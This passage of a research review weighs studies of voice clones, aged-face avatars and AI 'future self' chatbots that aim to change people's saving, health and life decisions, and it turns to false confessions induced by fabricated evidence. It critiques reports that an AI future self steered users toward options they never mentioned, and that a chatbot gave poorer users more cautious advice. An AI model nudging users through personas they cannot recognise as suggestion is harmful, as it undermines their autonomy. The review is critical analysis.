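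All three groups were generally more resilient about the failure afterwards, and more confident and motivated about the habit. The voice had no clear advantage over the text or imagination. With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and participants rated the clone's similarity to their real voice at only 2.9 out of 5. Still, most of the improvement seems to have come from thinking about the problem or answering the same questions a second time.

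The comments people wrote afterwards were more mixed. Many in the voice group said that hearing themselves was encouraging. But the voice group wrote about their past failure slightly less positively than the other groups did, and they tended to blame their own shortcomings, while the other groups pointed more to outside circumstances. These are loose patterns in a small number of comments, but they suggest a risk in using a person's own voice to talk about something that already makes them feel bad.

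*My Voice as a Daily Reminder* (Kim and Song, 2024) included a stranger's voice, which neither of those studies did. For two weeks, 63 people learning vocabulary got a daily reminder in their own voice, in somebody else's, or as a beep. Those who heard themselves completed the task on more days than those who heard the beep, but they also felt more uncomfortable. Kim and Song report no such advantage over the other person's voice, so the benefit may come from hearing a spoken reminder in any voice.

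Some designers have built conversational versions anyway. *InnerSelf* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects emotion in a user's speech and uses a language model to reply in a clone of the user's voice. If the user says they never get anything done on time, the clone might reply that they occasionally struggle with deadlines and can get better. Dai and colleagues had not yet tested the system on users, so the paper is evidence that it can be built, but not that it helps anyone.

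### Confiding in a clone

Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, tested a text chatbot that imitates its user. Their 180 participants had mild mental health concerns. Each began by comforting a chatbot that played a friend with impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud despite one's achievements. This gave the researchers a sample of how each person writes and supports others. A third then spent about ten minutes discussing a problem of their own with Sam, a counsellor chatbot. The rest talked with one of two versions of a clone built from their conversation with the friend.

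The clones copied how the user writes now but claimed to be the user's future self, who had already got through the present trouble. The researchers hoped this story would explain small differences in style and make the clones' optimism more plausible.

The 120 clone users averaged 22.4 on the engagement scale, slightly below the 23.4 for people who talked with Sam, the counsellor, and the difference was not significant. The paper's abstract reports significantly higher emotional and cognitive engagement with the clones than with the counsellor, but that is true only of the 53% of clone users who found their clone reasonably believable, who scored about 25.

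Shirvani and colleagues conclude that clones work when people believe in them. But they compared the more receptive half of the clone users with everyone who had talked with Sam, including those who found Sam unconvincing. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, and removing half of the clone users undid that. People who like chatbots are probably more inclined both to find a clone believable and to enjoy talking with it. The excluded clone users' scores work out at about 19 on average, well below Sam's, but that doesn't prove that an unconvincing clone puts people off, because those users probably liked chatbots less to begin with.

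Engagement did not seem to depend much on novelty. When 66 of the clone users returned for another conversation ten weeks later, their engagement was almost unchanged, although those who returned may have been the keener ones. Engagement also doesn't show that people felt better or changed their minds. One reason to take clones seriously as an influence is that people may tell them a lot. One participant reported sometimes being more honest with the clone than with a therapist.

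### When a likeness repels

The uncanny valley is the idea that figures that look almost human make people uneasy. *Face the Uncanny* (Weisman and Peña, 2021) connects this unease with the loss of trust that Hancock and Bailenson mention among people who saw a talking head with their own face. People know their own faces well, so they may be quick to notice small flaws. This could also explain why the exact copies in Fiedler and colleagues' experiment seemed slightly eerie.

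The talking-head result is a serious objection to the idea that a likeness always helps. But Weisman and Peña measured trust in AI technology, not whether viewers accept what the head tells them. Someone could find their double creepy and trust AI less as a result, but still do more press-ups.

The crudest likenesses have some of the best results, which is puzzling. Fox and Bailenson's figures barely resembled the students, and anyone could see that the billboards were edited. Perhaps people don't mind an obvious fake because they aren't expected to believe it, but react badly to one that is almost convincing. Alternatively, He and colleagues suggest that a likeness has to reach a certain quality, and that small flaws don't matter beyond that point. Their participants noticed unnatural facial expressions in the videos but still recognised themselves, whereas the cloned voices didn't sound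 enough like them. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to show people the same double at several levels of quality.

What the double does probably matters too. The more successful doubles mostly demonstrated something, such as an exercise or a product, which viewers could judge without asking whether the figure really was them. A double that talks has to sound like the person, and one that converses also has to know what the person knows. In Shirvani and colleagues' study, participants often lost faith in their clone when it didn't know about their careers or relationships, and then wrote shorter replies and avoided deeper subjects. A counsellor called Sam, who isn't meant to be the user, can ask about these things and remain believable.

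Better software should make faces and voices less eerie, so the 2021 result may not apply to the avatars people can make in late 2026. But better software won't necessarily help when the double doesn't match how people see themselves. Some clone users found their clone too kind and wise to be them, and one of them couldn't believe they would ever become that person. People with a low opinion of themselves may gain the most from an encouraging double, but they may also be the hardest to convince that it is them.

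## Does seeing your own aged face change saving, health or crime?

A picture of your own face at 65 is easier to believe than a clone that is kinder and wiser than you, because people expect to grow old. Researchers have been showing people such pictures for about fifteen years, mostly hoping to get them to save more.

The idea comes from philosophy. In 1984 Derek Parfit described a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may harm him decades later. The boy doesn't identify with the man he will become, and in some ways treats him as another person. People give little to strangers, so they may also give little to a future self who feels like one. But they make sacrifices for friends and family, and might do the same for a future self who felt as close as a friend.

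A picture could make a person's future self feel closer by making it concrete. Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) compare this in *Saving for retirement* to charities' stories about the people they help, which make readers more likely to donate.

### Measuring closeness to a later self

Psychologists call this closeness future self-continuity and usually measure it by questionnaire. In a common version, people see pairs of circles with increasing overlap, one circle for the present self and one for the future self, and pick the pair that fits them. Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026) use the circles to measure connectedness in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*. They also ask how clearly people can picture themselves in ten years (vividness) and how they feel when they think about their future (valence).

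Questionnaires about people's connection to their future selves don't all measure the same thing. A 2016 US government survey asked 6,394 adults how connected they felt to the person they would be in five years, on a scale from "completely different" (0) to "exactly the same" (100). The average was 68. A heavy drinker who is determined to quit might give a low number and still care a great deal about who he will be. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* (Ganschow, Zebel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes connection from similarity in its title.

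People with high scores in the US survey tended to have more savings, even after researchers adjusted for income, age, education and financial knowledge. That doesn't show that feeling close to a later self makes people save. Having savings may lead people to expect a stable life, or a secure job may lead to both the savings and the feeling. To find out, researchers have to change how close people feel to their later selves and see whether they save more.

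### The 2011 experiments

Hal Hershfield, Bailenson and colleagues published the best-known attempts in 2011. In one, 50 young adults put on a headset and looked into a virtual mirror for about a minute. Some saw an avatar with their current face, and others saw an aged version. After chatting with somebody in the virtual room, they took off the headset and divided an imaginary sum of money between retirement and other uses. People who had seen the aged face put an average of $172 into retirement, compared with $80 for the others.

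The amount more than doubled, but the evidence is weak. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.035 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. The more usual two-tailed test gives about 0.07. Answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of $214 in the aged group.

Seeing any elderly face might remind people of retirement, so the researchers ran another experiment with 21 people. Some saw their own aged face in the mirror, and the rest saw the aged face of another participant of the same sex and race. Everyone spent three minutes describing how they resembled the figure. The researchers then pretended the session had finished early and offered unrelated surveys to fill the time, so that participants wouldn't connect the money questions with the mirror.

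Participants chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and between spending during working life and spending in retirement. The researchers picked one answer at random and paid a third of the chosen amount, so someone who had chosen $30 in 27 days might receive $10 in 27 days.

Participants who had seen themselves were more patient, by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations on each task. This comparison isolates the effect of self-likeness, but each group had only about ten people and the p-value was 0.056, just short of significance. Explaining how you resemble an elderly stranger is also an odd task that may have put people off.

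Hershfield and colleagues then had people use a slider on a web page to choose what share of an imaginary salary to save, up to 10%. One group saw their aged face beside the slider, and it looked happier the more they saved. The other group saw their current face, which looked sadder the more they saved. The researchers intended the expressions as a nudge. People with the aged face chose to save more, but people who simply wanted to see themselves smile would also have saved more with the aged face than with the current one.

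*Looking Back From the Future* (Ganschow, Cornet and colleagues, 2021) describes another experiment from the same series. People who saw an aged picture of themselves rated their future self as 1.1 points more similar to them, on a seven-point scale, than the comparison group did. They also put more money into a hypothetical pension, and the difference in similarity statistically accounted for the extra saving, which fits the theory.

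### Real retirement accounts

Robalino and colleagues, including Hershfield, ran a far larger test with real money in Mexico in August 2018. They randomly split 48,853 clients of a pension fund, who all used a government savings app, in half. One half received eight messages that month inviting them to take a selfie and meet their future self. Software aged the face by about 20 years, and a caption asked how much they wanted to save so that the person in the picture could live well. The other half received ordinary reminders to save.

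Robalino and colleagues' headline figure is a 16% increase in the number of people who made a one-time contribution, not in the amount of money saved. In the selfie group, 412 people (1.7%) contributed, compared with 355 (1.5%) in the reminder group. The selfie group's contributions in August added up to 54% more money, but Robalino and colleagues urge caution because so few people contributed. They also estimate that a national version would bring in about 470 pesos for every peso spent, by extrapolating the same uncertain difference in money to 2.2 million app users.

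Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main outcomes: whether people signed up for recurring deposits and whether they made any voluntary contribution. The invitations had no statistically significant effect on either. The researchers added one-time contributions as an outcome later, saying they had overlooked them. That may well be true, but an outcome added afterwards provides weaker evidence than one registered in advance.

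The experiment also can't show that the face mattered. Only 28% of the selfie group took a selfie. That group's messages were also more intriguing than the ordinary reminders, and Robalino and colleagues accept that people may just have paid more attention to the decision. A fair comparison group would have received an equally intriguing invitation to see an elderly stranger.

An article from the Rotman School of Management describes field evidence that helping people imagine their future selves, without relying on a single picture, increases retirement saving. The article also reports that many earlier interventions based on this idea had failed to scale up to natural settings.

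Seeing their own aged faces has also changed how students approach financial questions. In *The future is now*, Sims, Raposo and colleagues randomly assigned 106 community-college students to view aged or same-aged avatars of themselves during a course on adjusting to college. Students who saw the aged version gave more correct answers on a financial literacy test and fewer "don't know" responses. Seeing an avatar doesn't teach finance, so they were probably more willing to try questions they could already answer. They were also more interested in workshops on investing and retirement, but not in ones on student aid or credit cards. These results are promising, but even students who attend a workshop may not save anything.

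### When the picture is unwelcome

Many people don't enjoy seeing themselves old. In *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, Yeung and Chung (2025) studied 203 workers in Hong Kong with an average age of 41. Those who saw an aged photo of themselves felt more negative about their future self than those who saw a current photo. These negative reactions were linked to feeling less close to that self over the next five days, and in turn to slightly less retirement planning six months later. In the 2011 virtual mirror experiment, however, those who saw their aged face reported no more negative emotion than the others.

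The link is an indirect effect, a statistical path from the photo through emotion and closeness to planning. It doesn't establish that the photo reduced planning overall, since the photo may also have encouraged planning in other ways. Still, designers of these tools hope for the opposite effect. Age may explain the difference from 2011, when the participants were about 20 and could treat their old face as a curiosity.

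### Delinquents and offenders

Much crime brings an immediate gain and later harm to the offender, so criminologists have tried the same approach. *Looking Back From the Future* describes a study by van Gelder and colleagues in which high-school students received a daily message from a social media account whose profile picture was their own aged face. They began to picture their future self slightly more vividly, and reported less delinquency while the study lasted. In another experiment, university students who saw their aged avatar in a virtual mirror were less likely to cheat afterwards than those who saw an avatar of their current self.

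van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior*, then worked with 24 convicted men, who were 24 years old on average. Each man began in a virtual body with his current face and said which of various habits, such as exercising or taking drugs, applied to him. He then switched to a body with his face ten years older and judged whether those habits were good or bad for that older self. Finally, he gave advice as the older man and listened to it as the younger one.

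A week later, the 21 men still taking part reported 2.8 self-defeating behaviours on average, down from 3.3. Despite the paper's title, this fall was not statistically significant, even on a one-tailed test. On individual questions, the number of men who had drunk alcohol fell from 11 to 6, and the number who had overspent fell from 15 to 11. Because the researchers tested several questions, these two drops could easily be due to chance.

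The study had no randomised control group. The researchers later surveyed 23 other offenders twice, a week apart, without putting them in virtual reality, and saw no significant change. But these men initially reported only 2.3 self-defeating behaviours, so they had less room to improve. A week of self-reported habits also doesn't show whether an offender will commit fewer crimes.

The men also saw fewer opportunities ahead of them a week after the session than they had right after it. Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that the exercise made the men realise how much their past choices had limited them, and that this may be a necessary step towards change. That realisation could equally discourage someone who already has little hope.

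### Selfies with sun damage

Health campaigners use aged faces differently, to warn people what a habit will do to their looks as well as to show them an older self. *Effect of a Face-Aging Mobile App–Based Intervention on Skin Cancer Protection Behavior* (Brinker, Faria and colleagues, 2020) tested Sunface, an app that adds wrinkles, spots and possible skin cancers to a selfie depending on how much sun the person gets.

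A trial in the Brazilian city of Itauna randomly assigned 52 classes, with 1,573 pupils in total, to get either a 45-minute lesson or no lesson. Medical students taught the lesson and projected the pupils' altered selfies in front of everyone. Six months later, the share of pupils who said they used sunscreen every day had risen from 15% to 23% in the classes that got the lesson and stayed at about 15% in the others.

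Nearly all of this gain came from girls. Among boys, the difference between treated and untreated classes was about 3 percentage points and not statistically significant. The share of girls in the treated classes who had tanned in the past month fell from 24% to 13% after three months, but rose to 20% after six.

The largest change was in how many pupils checked their own skin for signs of cancer. The share who had done so in the past six months rose from 25% to 49% in the treated classes and hardly changed in the others. A good lesson on skin cancer could produce that rise without any selfies, and the trial did not include such a lesson for comparison. Pupils may also have given the answers they knew the researchers wanted. By six months, 17% of pupils in the treated classes had dropped out, compared with 6% in the others, although Brinker and colleagues found no sign that this had distorted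 the results.

They also mention promising studies that used face-ageing to discourage tobacco use. Smoking would be a better test than sunscreen in one respect, because researchers can use a breath test to check people's claims that they have quit.

### Do people need to see the face?

*Connecting people with their future self improves health beliefs, intentions and behaviour* (Raad, Huijg and van Bodegom, 2026) reports on three ways of connecting visitors to a Dutch music festival in 2023 with their older selves. Some got a Snapchat filter that aged their face and a three-minute recording that guided them to imagine being old. Others estimated their life expectancy and adjusted it for their habits, or danced in a suit that imitates stiff joints and poor eyesight.

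Across all 659 participants, intentions to live healthily rose by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. The rise in the filter group was also 0.06 but not significant, and the three methods did not differ significantly on any measure. The study wasn't randomised and had no untreated group, and 59% of participants had been drinking or taking drugs. Raad and colleagues offered everyone a snack at the end, and people with stronger intentions chose healthier ones. But they didn't measure snack choices beforehand, so their data don't establish the title's claim that behaviour improved.

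Many successful future-self exercises use no picture. Ganschow, Zebel and colleagues list studies in which people wrote about their future self or imagined it, and afterwards saved more, exercised more, procrastinated less or reported less delinquency. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a review of how people weigh present against future, cites a meta-analysis of episodic future thinking, the practice of imagining specific events in one's own future. The meta-analysis found about as large a benefit for health choices, such as overeating, as for choices about money. These results support the idea that thinking about the future helps people act for it, but they make it harder to attribute the effects of aged-face exercises to the face itself. A picture may mainly help people who find it difficult to imagine themselves old.

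### Six months later

The 2026 trial by van Gelder and colleagues is the best evidence on whether the effects last. They randomly assigned 321 first-year students in the Netherlands to an app, virtual reality or a control group, with 107 in each. Everyone set personal goals. App users then spent about five minutes a day for three weeks on exercises and messages from an avatar of themselves ten years older. The virtual reality group had three half-hour sessions, in which they asked their older self questions, then switched into its body to answer.

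Immediately after the three weeks, both treated groups felt more connected to their future self than the control group did (d = 0.43), pictured it more vividly, and felt more positive about their future. Connectedness and vividness declined over the next six months. The paper's abstract calls this decline small, but the reported effect sizes imply that about two-thirds or more of the gain was lost, leaving a d of roughly 0.1. The positive feelings about the future declined less.

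The students' behaviour changed much less. Neither version affected self-defeating behaviour, such as skipping classes, at any point, and university records showed no improvement in their grades. The trial could have missed a small benefit, and most of the students were women studying education or psychology, who may have had few bad habits to begin with. Students in the virtual reality group reported much more progress on their weekly goals, but a researcher met them every week and helped them set those goals, which alone could explain the difference. They made no more progress on their monthly goals than the other students.

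On this evidence, a simulated future self can change how people feel for several weeks, but the change mostly fades and doesn't reliably affect their behavior. The main exception is the Brazilian sunscreen result, which relies on pupils' own reports. If the effect is real, one reason may be that Sunface showed pupils a specific harm and an easy way to reduce it, while the Dutch students had to work out for themselves what their older selves would want.

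## What happens when an AI future self talks with you?

An AI future self can describe what it would want in as much detail as people ask for, whereas with an aged photograph they have to imagine it. But conversation makes the experiments harder to interpret, because people may change just from discussing their lives, whoever they talk to.

Most of the evidence comes from a team centred on the MIT Media Lab, working with Hershfield, who led the 2011 experiments with aged faces.

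### Texting with yourself at 60

In the team's earliest large experiment, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) recruited 400 people aged 18 to 30. They analysed results from 344, after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. People in the main group answered questions about their life and hopes, saw a portrait of themselves aged to 60, and exchanged text messages with this older self for 10 to 30 minutes. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the replies. Its instructions described the older self as successful in the user's hoped-for career and able to give "definitive advice", but also required it to mention that the future might turn out differently.

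One comparison group answered the same life questions but didn't chat, a second chatted with a generic assistant, and a third only filled in the surveys that everyone took before and after. The table shows each group's average change on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Future self | Generic chatbot | Life questions only | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
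| Feeling unmotivated | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| Feeling overwhelmed | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

Future self-continuity rose significantly more in the future-self group than in any other. But people who only answered the life questions gained about half as much, so part of the benefit probably comes from thinking about one's life in an organised way.

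The future self's clearest advantage was in similarity, or how much people expected their 60-year-old selves to resemble their present selves. Similarity rose by 0.58 points after the chat and by only 0.13 after the questions alone. But the researchers had designed the character to use phrases like "when I was your age" and to point out what it had in common with the user, so people would naturally report more resemblance after talking with it for ten minutes. The chat did not significantly outperform the questions on vividness.

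Anxiety fell significantly more among people who talked with their future self than in the two groups that didn't chat. The difference from the generic chatbot group was just short of significance (p = 0.059), and that test's reported degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people included, imply 380 participants instead of 344. Feelings of being overwhelmed fell by exactly the same amount in both chat groups, and their overall change in negative emotion did not differ significantly.

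Talking with a future self had no significant effect on optimism, self-esteem, self-reflection or how much people considered the consequences of their actions. Only users of the generic chatbot improved significantly more in agency, the sense of being able to pursue one's goals, than people who just took the surveys.

The final groups had 73 people in the future-self group and 103 in the generic chatbot group. If more people had technical trouble with the longer, more complicated session, the exclusions could have made the groups less comparable. People also took the surveys right after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone was less anxious the next day.

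The tool is free online for people who agree to take part in the research, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Young Adults, With an AI Bot, Chat With Their 60-Year-Old Selves*. Even if these conversations calm people on average, a few could upset someone badly. In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, a reporter asks an AI future self about its biggest regrets. It answers that it neglected its mother to finish its first book, and that she died unexpectedly before the book came out.

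### Does a talking face add anything?

Albrecht and colleagues used Claude 4, a newer model from Anthropic, and had 23 people in each group. After adjusting for people's starting scores, future self-continuity was higher than in the impersonal control group by 0.60 points with text, 0.76 with a cloned voice and 0.74 with a talking face. All three gains were statistically significant but did not differ significantly from one another.

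The talking face scored highest on vividness, at 1.08 points above the control, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text. But it was the only version that did not significantly improve how positively people saw their future self. People also rated it slightly less realistic (5.4 out of 7, against 5.5 for voice and 5.7 for text). A moving copy of their own face may give people more flaws to notice, though chance could easily explain such small differences.

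These results don't show that the three versions are equally good. With 23 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is around 0.85, which is larger than most effects in this field. Animating the face could add a useful benefit that the experiment missed, though the results make a very large benefit unlikely. The experiment didn't test the aged face itself, since all three versions included it.

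The abstract also overstates the emotional benefits when it says that all three versions significantly improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the control. Hope rose within each of the three groups and motivation rose in two, but neither rose significantly more than in the control group once the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the quality of the language model matters more than the format, partly because Claude 4 scored 40.8% higher than GPT-3.5 in a comparison of models. The models in that comparison talked with five simulated participants based on real profiles, not with people, and another language model, from OpenAI, graded the conversations. Better models may well make better future selves, but one model's grades are weak evidence about how people would feel.

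The format may affect what people talk about. Careers and business made up 53% of messages in the text conversations. Reflections on life and the future made up 19% of messages in text, 26% with the voice, and 31% with the talking face. Since each group had only 23 people, a few talkative ones could account for much of this difference. If the pattern holds, someone choosing a pension might do better with text, while people would say more about what they want from life when talking to a face.

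### Choosing between two lives

The life-paths experiment comes closest to testing whether a simulation of yourself can change your mind about something important. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a real decision they expected to make within a year. Of these decisions, 37% were about education, 26% about careers and 17% about moving somewhere new. One person was choosing between medical school and full-time currency trading, and another between law school and starting a family.

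Before and after the session, participants said which option they favoured. Some met only an older self who had taken option A, and others met only one who had taken option B. A third group met both, and a fourth met both plus an older self who had taken an option the system invented. The control group did not meet any older selves.

The table gives the share of each group that moved towards the options in question. The head counts are those that best fit the published percentages. The last two columns are this report's recalculations from those counts, using Fisher's exact test, which the researchers name. The test calculates how often a gap at least this large would appear if the same people were shuffled between the two groups at random.

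| Future selves met | Change counted | With AI | Control | Published p | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | To A | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| B only | To B | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 2 of 37 (5.3%) | 0.054 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| A and B | To either | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| A, B and an invented option | To the invented option, or another new one | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

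The abstract says that meeting a single future self "significantly increased shifts toward the presented option". Even the published p-values don't support this, since both are above 0.05, and the results section calls them only marginally significant. The recalculated p-values provide much weaker evidence, and the difference for option A amounts to four people.

The control figure for option B is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 5.3% in one place and 2.7%, or one person, in another. The lower figure fits the other results better, because three people moving to A and one moving to B add up to the four in the table. With one person instead of two, the recalculated p-values for B fall to 0.06 one-sided and 0.11 two-sided, which is close to the published value but still not significant.

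The results for two selves and for the invented option are more robust. Their published p-values exactly match one-sided tests, but two-sided tests also give p-values below 0.05. Neither two-sided p-value is below 0.0125, the threshold after a standard correction for four comparisons. The results are promising, but the study was small and someone should repeat it.

### Do two opposed selves cancel out?

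People who met both selves moved to each option about as often as people who met only the self for that option. The percentages imply that, of the 38 people who met both, eight (21%) moved to A and five (13%) moved to B, compared with 18% and 15% of those who met only one. The combined figure of 34.2% is about twice as high because it counts people who moved in either direction, while the figures for a single self count only those who moved towards it.

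So adding a rival future self doesn't seem to have made either self less appealing. One explanation is that people change their minds when they hear a good case for the option they were inclined to reject. Someone leaning towards law school learns little from a future self who is a happy lawyer, but may be swayed by one who is a happy doctor. When both appear, everyone hears the case for the option they were leaning against, and some people switch in each direction.

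This also limited how many people in the single-self groups could switch to their future self's option. Before the session, 107 of the 192 participants already favoured A. If the groups were similar, just over half of the people who met the B self could have moved to B, but only about 17 of the 38 who met the A self could have moved to A, and seven did. A single future self might therefore be quite persuasive among people who disagree with it. But if the group that met the A self happened to include a few more people who favoured B at the start, the figure would have risen without any persuasion.

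Poonsiriwong and colleagues also modelled who changed their mind, and report that people switched more often if they found the future self persuasive or began with a stronger sense of agency. Neither result reached significance (p = 0.074 and 0.062) in a model with 34 terms and fewer than 200 people. UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self Grow More* nonetheless calls the agency finding a key nuance. One clear result was that people who had switched expressed weaker intentions to follow through. They may have been trying out a new preference without yet committing to it.

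Gupta reports that the future selves were all successful because imagining bad futures can distress people. So the person considering currency trading would not have met a future self who had lost their savings. Psychologist Anne Wilson told Gupta that a chatbot could help people picture attainable goals, but could do the opposite if it reinforced fantasies. The experiment measured whether people changed their minds, but did not measure whether they made better choices.

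### An option the user never mentioned

When users supply both options, the software can only strengthen or weaken an idea they already had. In the group with three selves, the language model also supplied an idea. It identified the kind of decision the user faced, picked an alternative that suited their stated values, and wrote a story of a happy life based on it. Then a figure with the user's aged face and cloned voice described that life as if it had lived it.

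UCLA Anderson Review says the researchers deliberately kept the future selves from making suggestions. That may be true in the narrow sense that the character doesn't have to say "you should become a professor", but showing a user a contented older self who became a professor still suggests that career. The suggestion is also harder to recognise because it takes the form of a memory. Users may ask whether the life sounds appealing without asking why the system chose it over other possible lives.

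Eight of the 40 people adopted the invented option. Comparing them with the control group is unfair because nobody offered the control group a new idea, so its members could choose something other than A or B only by thinking of it themselves. The result shows that some people accept a specific, well-chosen suggestion. A sentence on the screen, such as "Have you considered teaching bioengineering?", might have worked just as well.

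Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, told Gupta that the result shows people can imagine futures they would not have thought of on their own. Careers advisers also try to help people do this, and it could help someone stuck between two bad options. The decision scientist Simon van Baal was more sceptical. He pointed out that companies can use novelty to lure people to worse products, and that the experiment can't show whether a suggestion meets a deeper wish or is merely new.

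Gupta describes preliminary research in which a chatbot advised hypothetical people with higher incomes to dream big, and those with lower incomes to take fewer risks and look for stability. A future-self system with the same tendency would invent bolder lives for richer users. Each user would see only their own older self, so none could notice the pattern.

### Was it the likeness?

None of these experiments compared the user's own likeness with a stranger's, but participants' ratings of what they valued give a hint about how much the likeness mattered. In the life-paths experiment, they gave the future self's reasoning about achievements and life satisfaction 5.85 out of 7, its sense of meaning and purpose 5.70, its visual realism 5.33, and emotional connection 5.01. UCLA Anderson Review reports slightly different averages, but reasoning and meaning still rank above visual realism. However,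 people often don't know what influenced them, and a face could make an argument more convincing without their noticing.

The experiment also casts doubt on the theory that simulations work by making people feel closer to their future selves, even if the AI did change more people's decisions. This feeling, called future self-continuity, rose by 0.36 points in the control group and by 0.32 to 0.51 points in the groups that met future selves, with no significant difference between groups.

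*Possible You*, a study of career choice by Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, had groups that could have helped to isolate the effect of the likeness. It randomly assigned 209 people aged 18 to 24 to five groups. One group saw a single future self and another saw six, with portraits made from the participant's own photograph and stories in the first person. Two other groups read about careers in the third person, one about a single career and the other about six, without personalised pictures. The last group browsed a US government careers website.

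The paper doesn't report how the personal and impersonal versions compared. It found that people who saw six options had significantly higher future self-continuity than those who browsed the website, while people who saw one option did not. The researchers credit this to meeting several possible selves. But they merged the personal and impersonal groups for this analysis, so 37 of the 78 people in the six-option group had never seen a picture of themselves. The benefit may come from reading about a range of careers.

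*Possible You* also found that people who thought the content was realistic felt closer to their future selves and more committed to a career. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could run the other way, since people who already feel sure of their future may find any picture of it more believable. The images came from an older model, and one participant said the portrait "made me chuckle".

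Talking with an AI can make people less committed to their plans even when the AI doesn't imitate them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people did a series of career exercises either with OpenAI's GPT-4o or in an online journal. One exercise asked them to imagine their future self, but the chatbot didn't play that self. The people who talked with the chatbot finished the programme less committed to their career plans than those who kept a journal. This suggests another explanation for the life-paths results, which is that discussing a decision with an AI weakens people's preferences, whoever the AI is pretending to be.

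*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment on climate communication in which 1,654 American parents received a factual report, a letter from a stranger in the future, or a letter from their own future child. Comparing the two kinds of letter separates the effect of the personal connection from that of the storytelling. A future-self experiment could easily make a similar comparison between a participant's future self and an older stranger who had taken the same path.

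### From feelings to behaviour

All the outcomes measured so far are answers people gave within minutes of the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recorded which option people said they preferred, but no follow-up has shown whether anyone enrolled, resigned or moved.

In *Chatbot-Based Future-Thinking Interventions For Reducing Impulsivity and Promoting Healthier Dietary Choices*, Enkmann, Beermann and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 381 people to talk with a simulated future self, do future-thinking exercises with a chatbot, or join a comparison group. Neither chatbot made people less impulsive or led them to choose healthier food. The researchers saw some promise in the exercises for making the future more relatable, but did not report the same for the simulated self.

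This trial deserves more weight on behaviour than its predecessors because it was larger than any of the experiments above in which people talked with a future self, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Pataranutaporn also co-wrote it, so the null result didn't come from a rival team with a reason to doubt the method. The result agrees with the Dutch trial by van Gelder and colleagues, where three weeks with an interactive older self had no effect on impulsivity.

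Eating habits and impulsivity may be harder to change than a career decision. Someone torn between two futures needs only a little persuasion to switch preference, while someone who eats badly has to resist the same temptation every day. That would explain why a ten-minute conversation could shift a stated preference without changing habits. It would also mean that AI future selves have the most influence over people who are already undecided, on choices they make once and may find hard to reverse.

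## Can fabricated evidence about yourself lead you to confess?

Fabricated evidence about a person can sometimes overcome their own memory of what happened. Since the 1990s, psychologists have got many innocent people to confess to minor misdeeds by confronting them with false evidence, and some of them came to believe they were guilty.

### Giving in and coming to believe

*Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of false confession that an interrogation can produce. In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows they are innocent but confesses to end the questioning, avoid a harsher punishment or go home. In an internalised false confession, the suspect comes to believe they did it, or may have, and sometimes invents memories to match.

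False evidence can lead people to confess whether or not it convinces them that they are guilty. Someone who is certain of their innocence still has to worry that other people will believe a damning video. If denial looks hopeless, confessing may seem the least bad way out.

Believing the accusation takes a further step, which Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, explain with a model developed by Mazzoni and colleagues. People accused of something they don't remember usually reject the accusation at first, and they can keep rejecting it if they think "I would remember that". But if the evidence makes them doubt their memory, they look for another source of information about what happened, and the most obvious one is the evidence itself. If the model is right, false evidence should convince people of forgettable acts much more easily than of memorable ones.

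### The forbidden key

In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) accused students of pressing a forbidden key, an act that would be very easy to forget. Each student typed letters while another person read them aloud, at either 43 or 67 letters a minute. The experimenter had warned them not to touch the ALT key, saying it would crash the computer and destroy the data. After about a minute, the computer crashed, as the researchers had arranged, and the experimenter accused the student of hitting the key.

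All the students were innocent, and all at first denied hitting the key. The person reading the letters, who was working for the researchers, then claimed in some sessions to have seen the student hit it and in the others to have seen nothing. The experimenter asked each student to sign a confession.

The false witness raised the share of students who signed from 48% to 94%. All of the students who had typed fast and faced a witness signed, compared with 35% of those who had typed slowly and faced no witness.

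Students could sign a confession without believing it, so the researchers had a second accomplice ask them privately what had happened. In the group with fast typing and a false witness, 65% said they had hit the key. People in this group were also more likely than those who had typed slowly without a witness to invent details of how they had done it.

Almost half of the students signed without any false evidence, so an accusation from the person in charge was often enough. Since it's easy to hit a wrong key without noticing, a student who had just seen the computer crash, and who trusted the experimenter and the witness, had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that they must have caused it.

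### A doctored video of yourself

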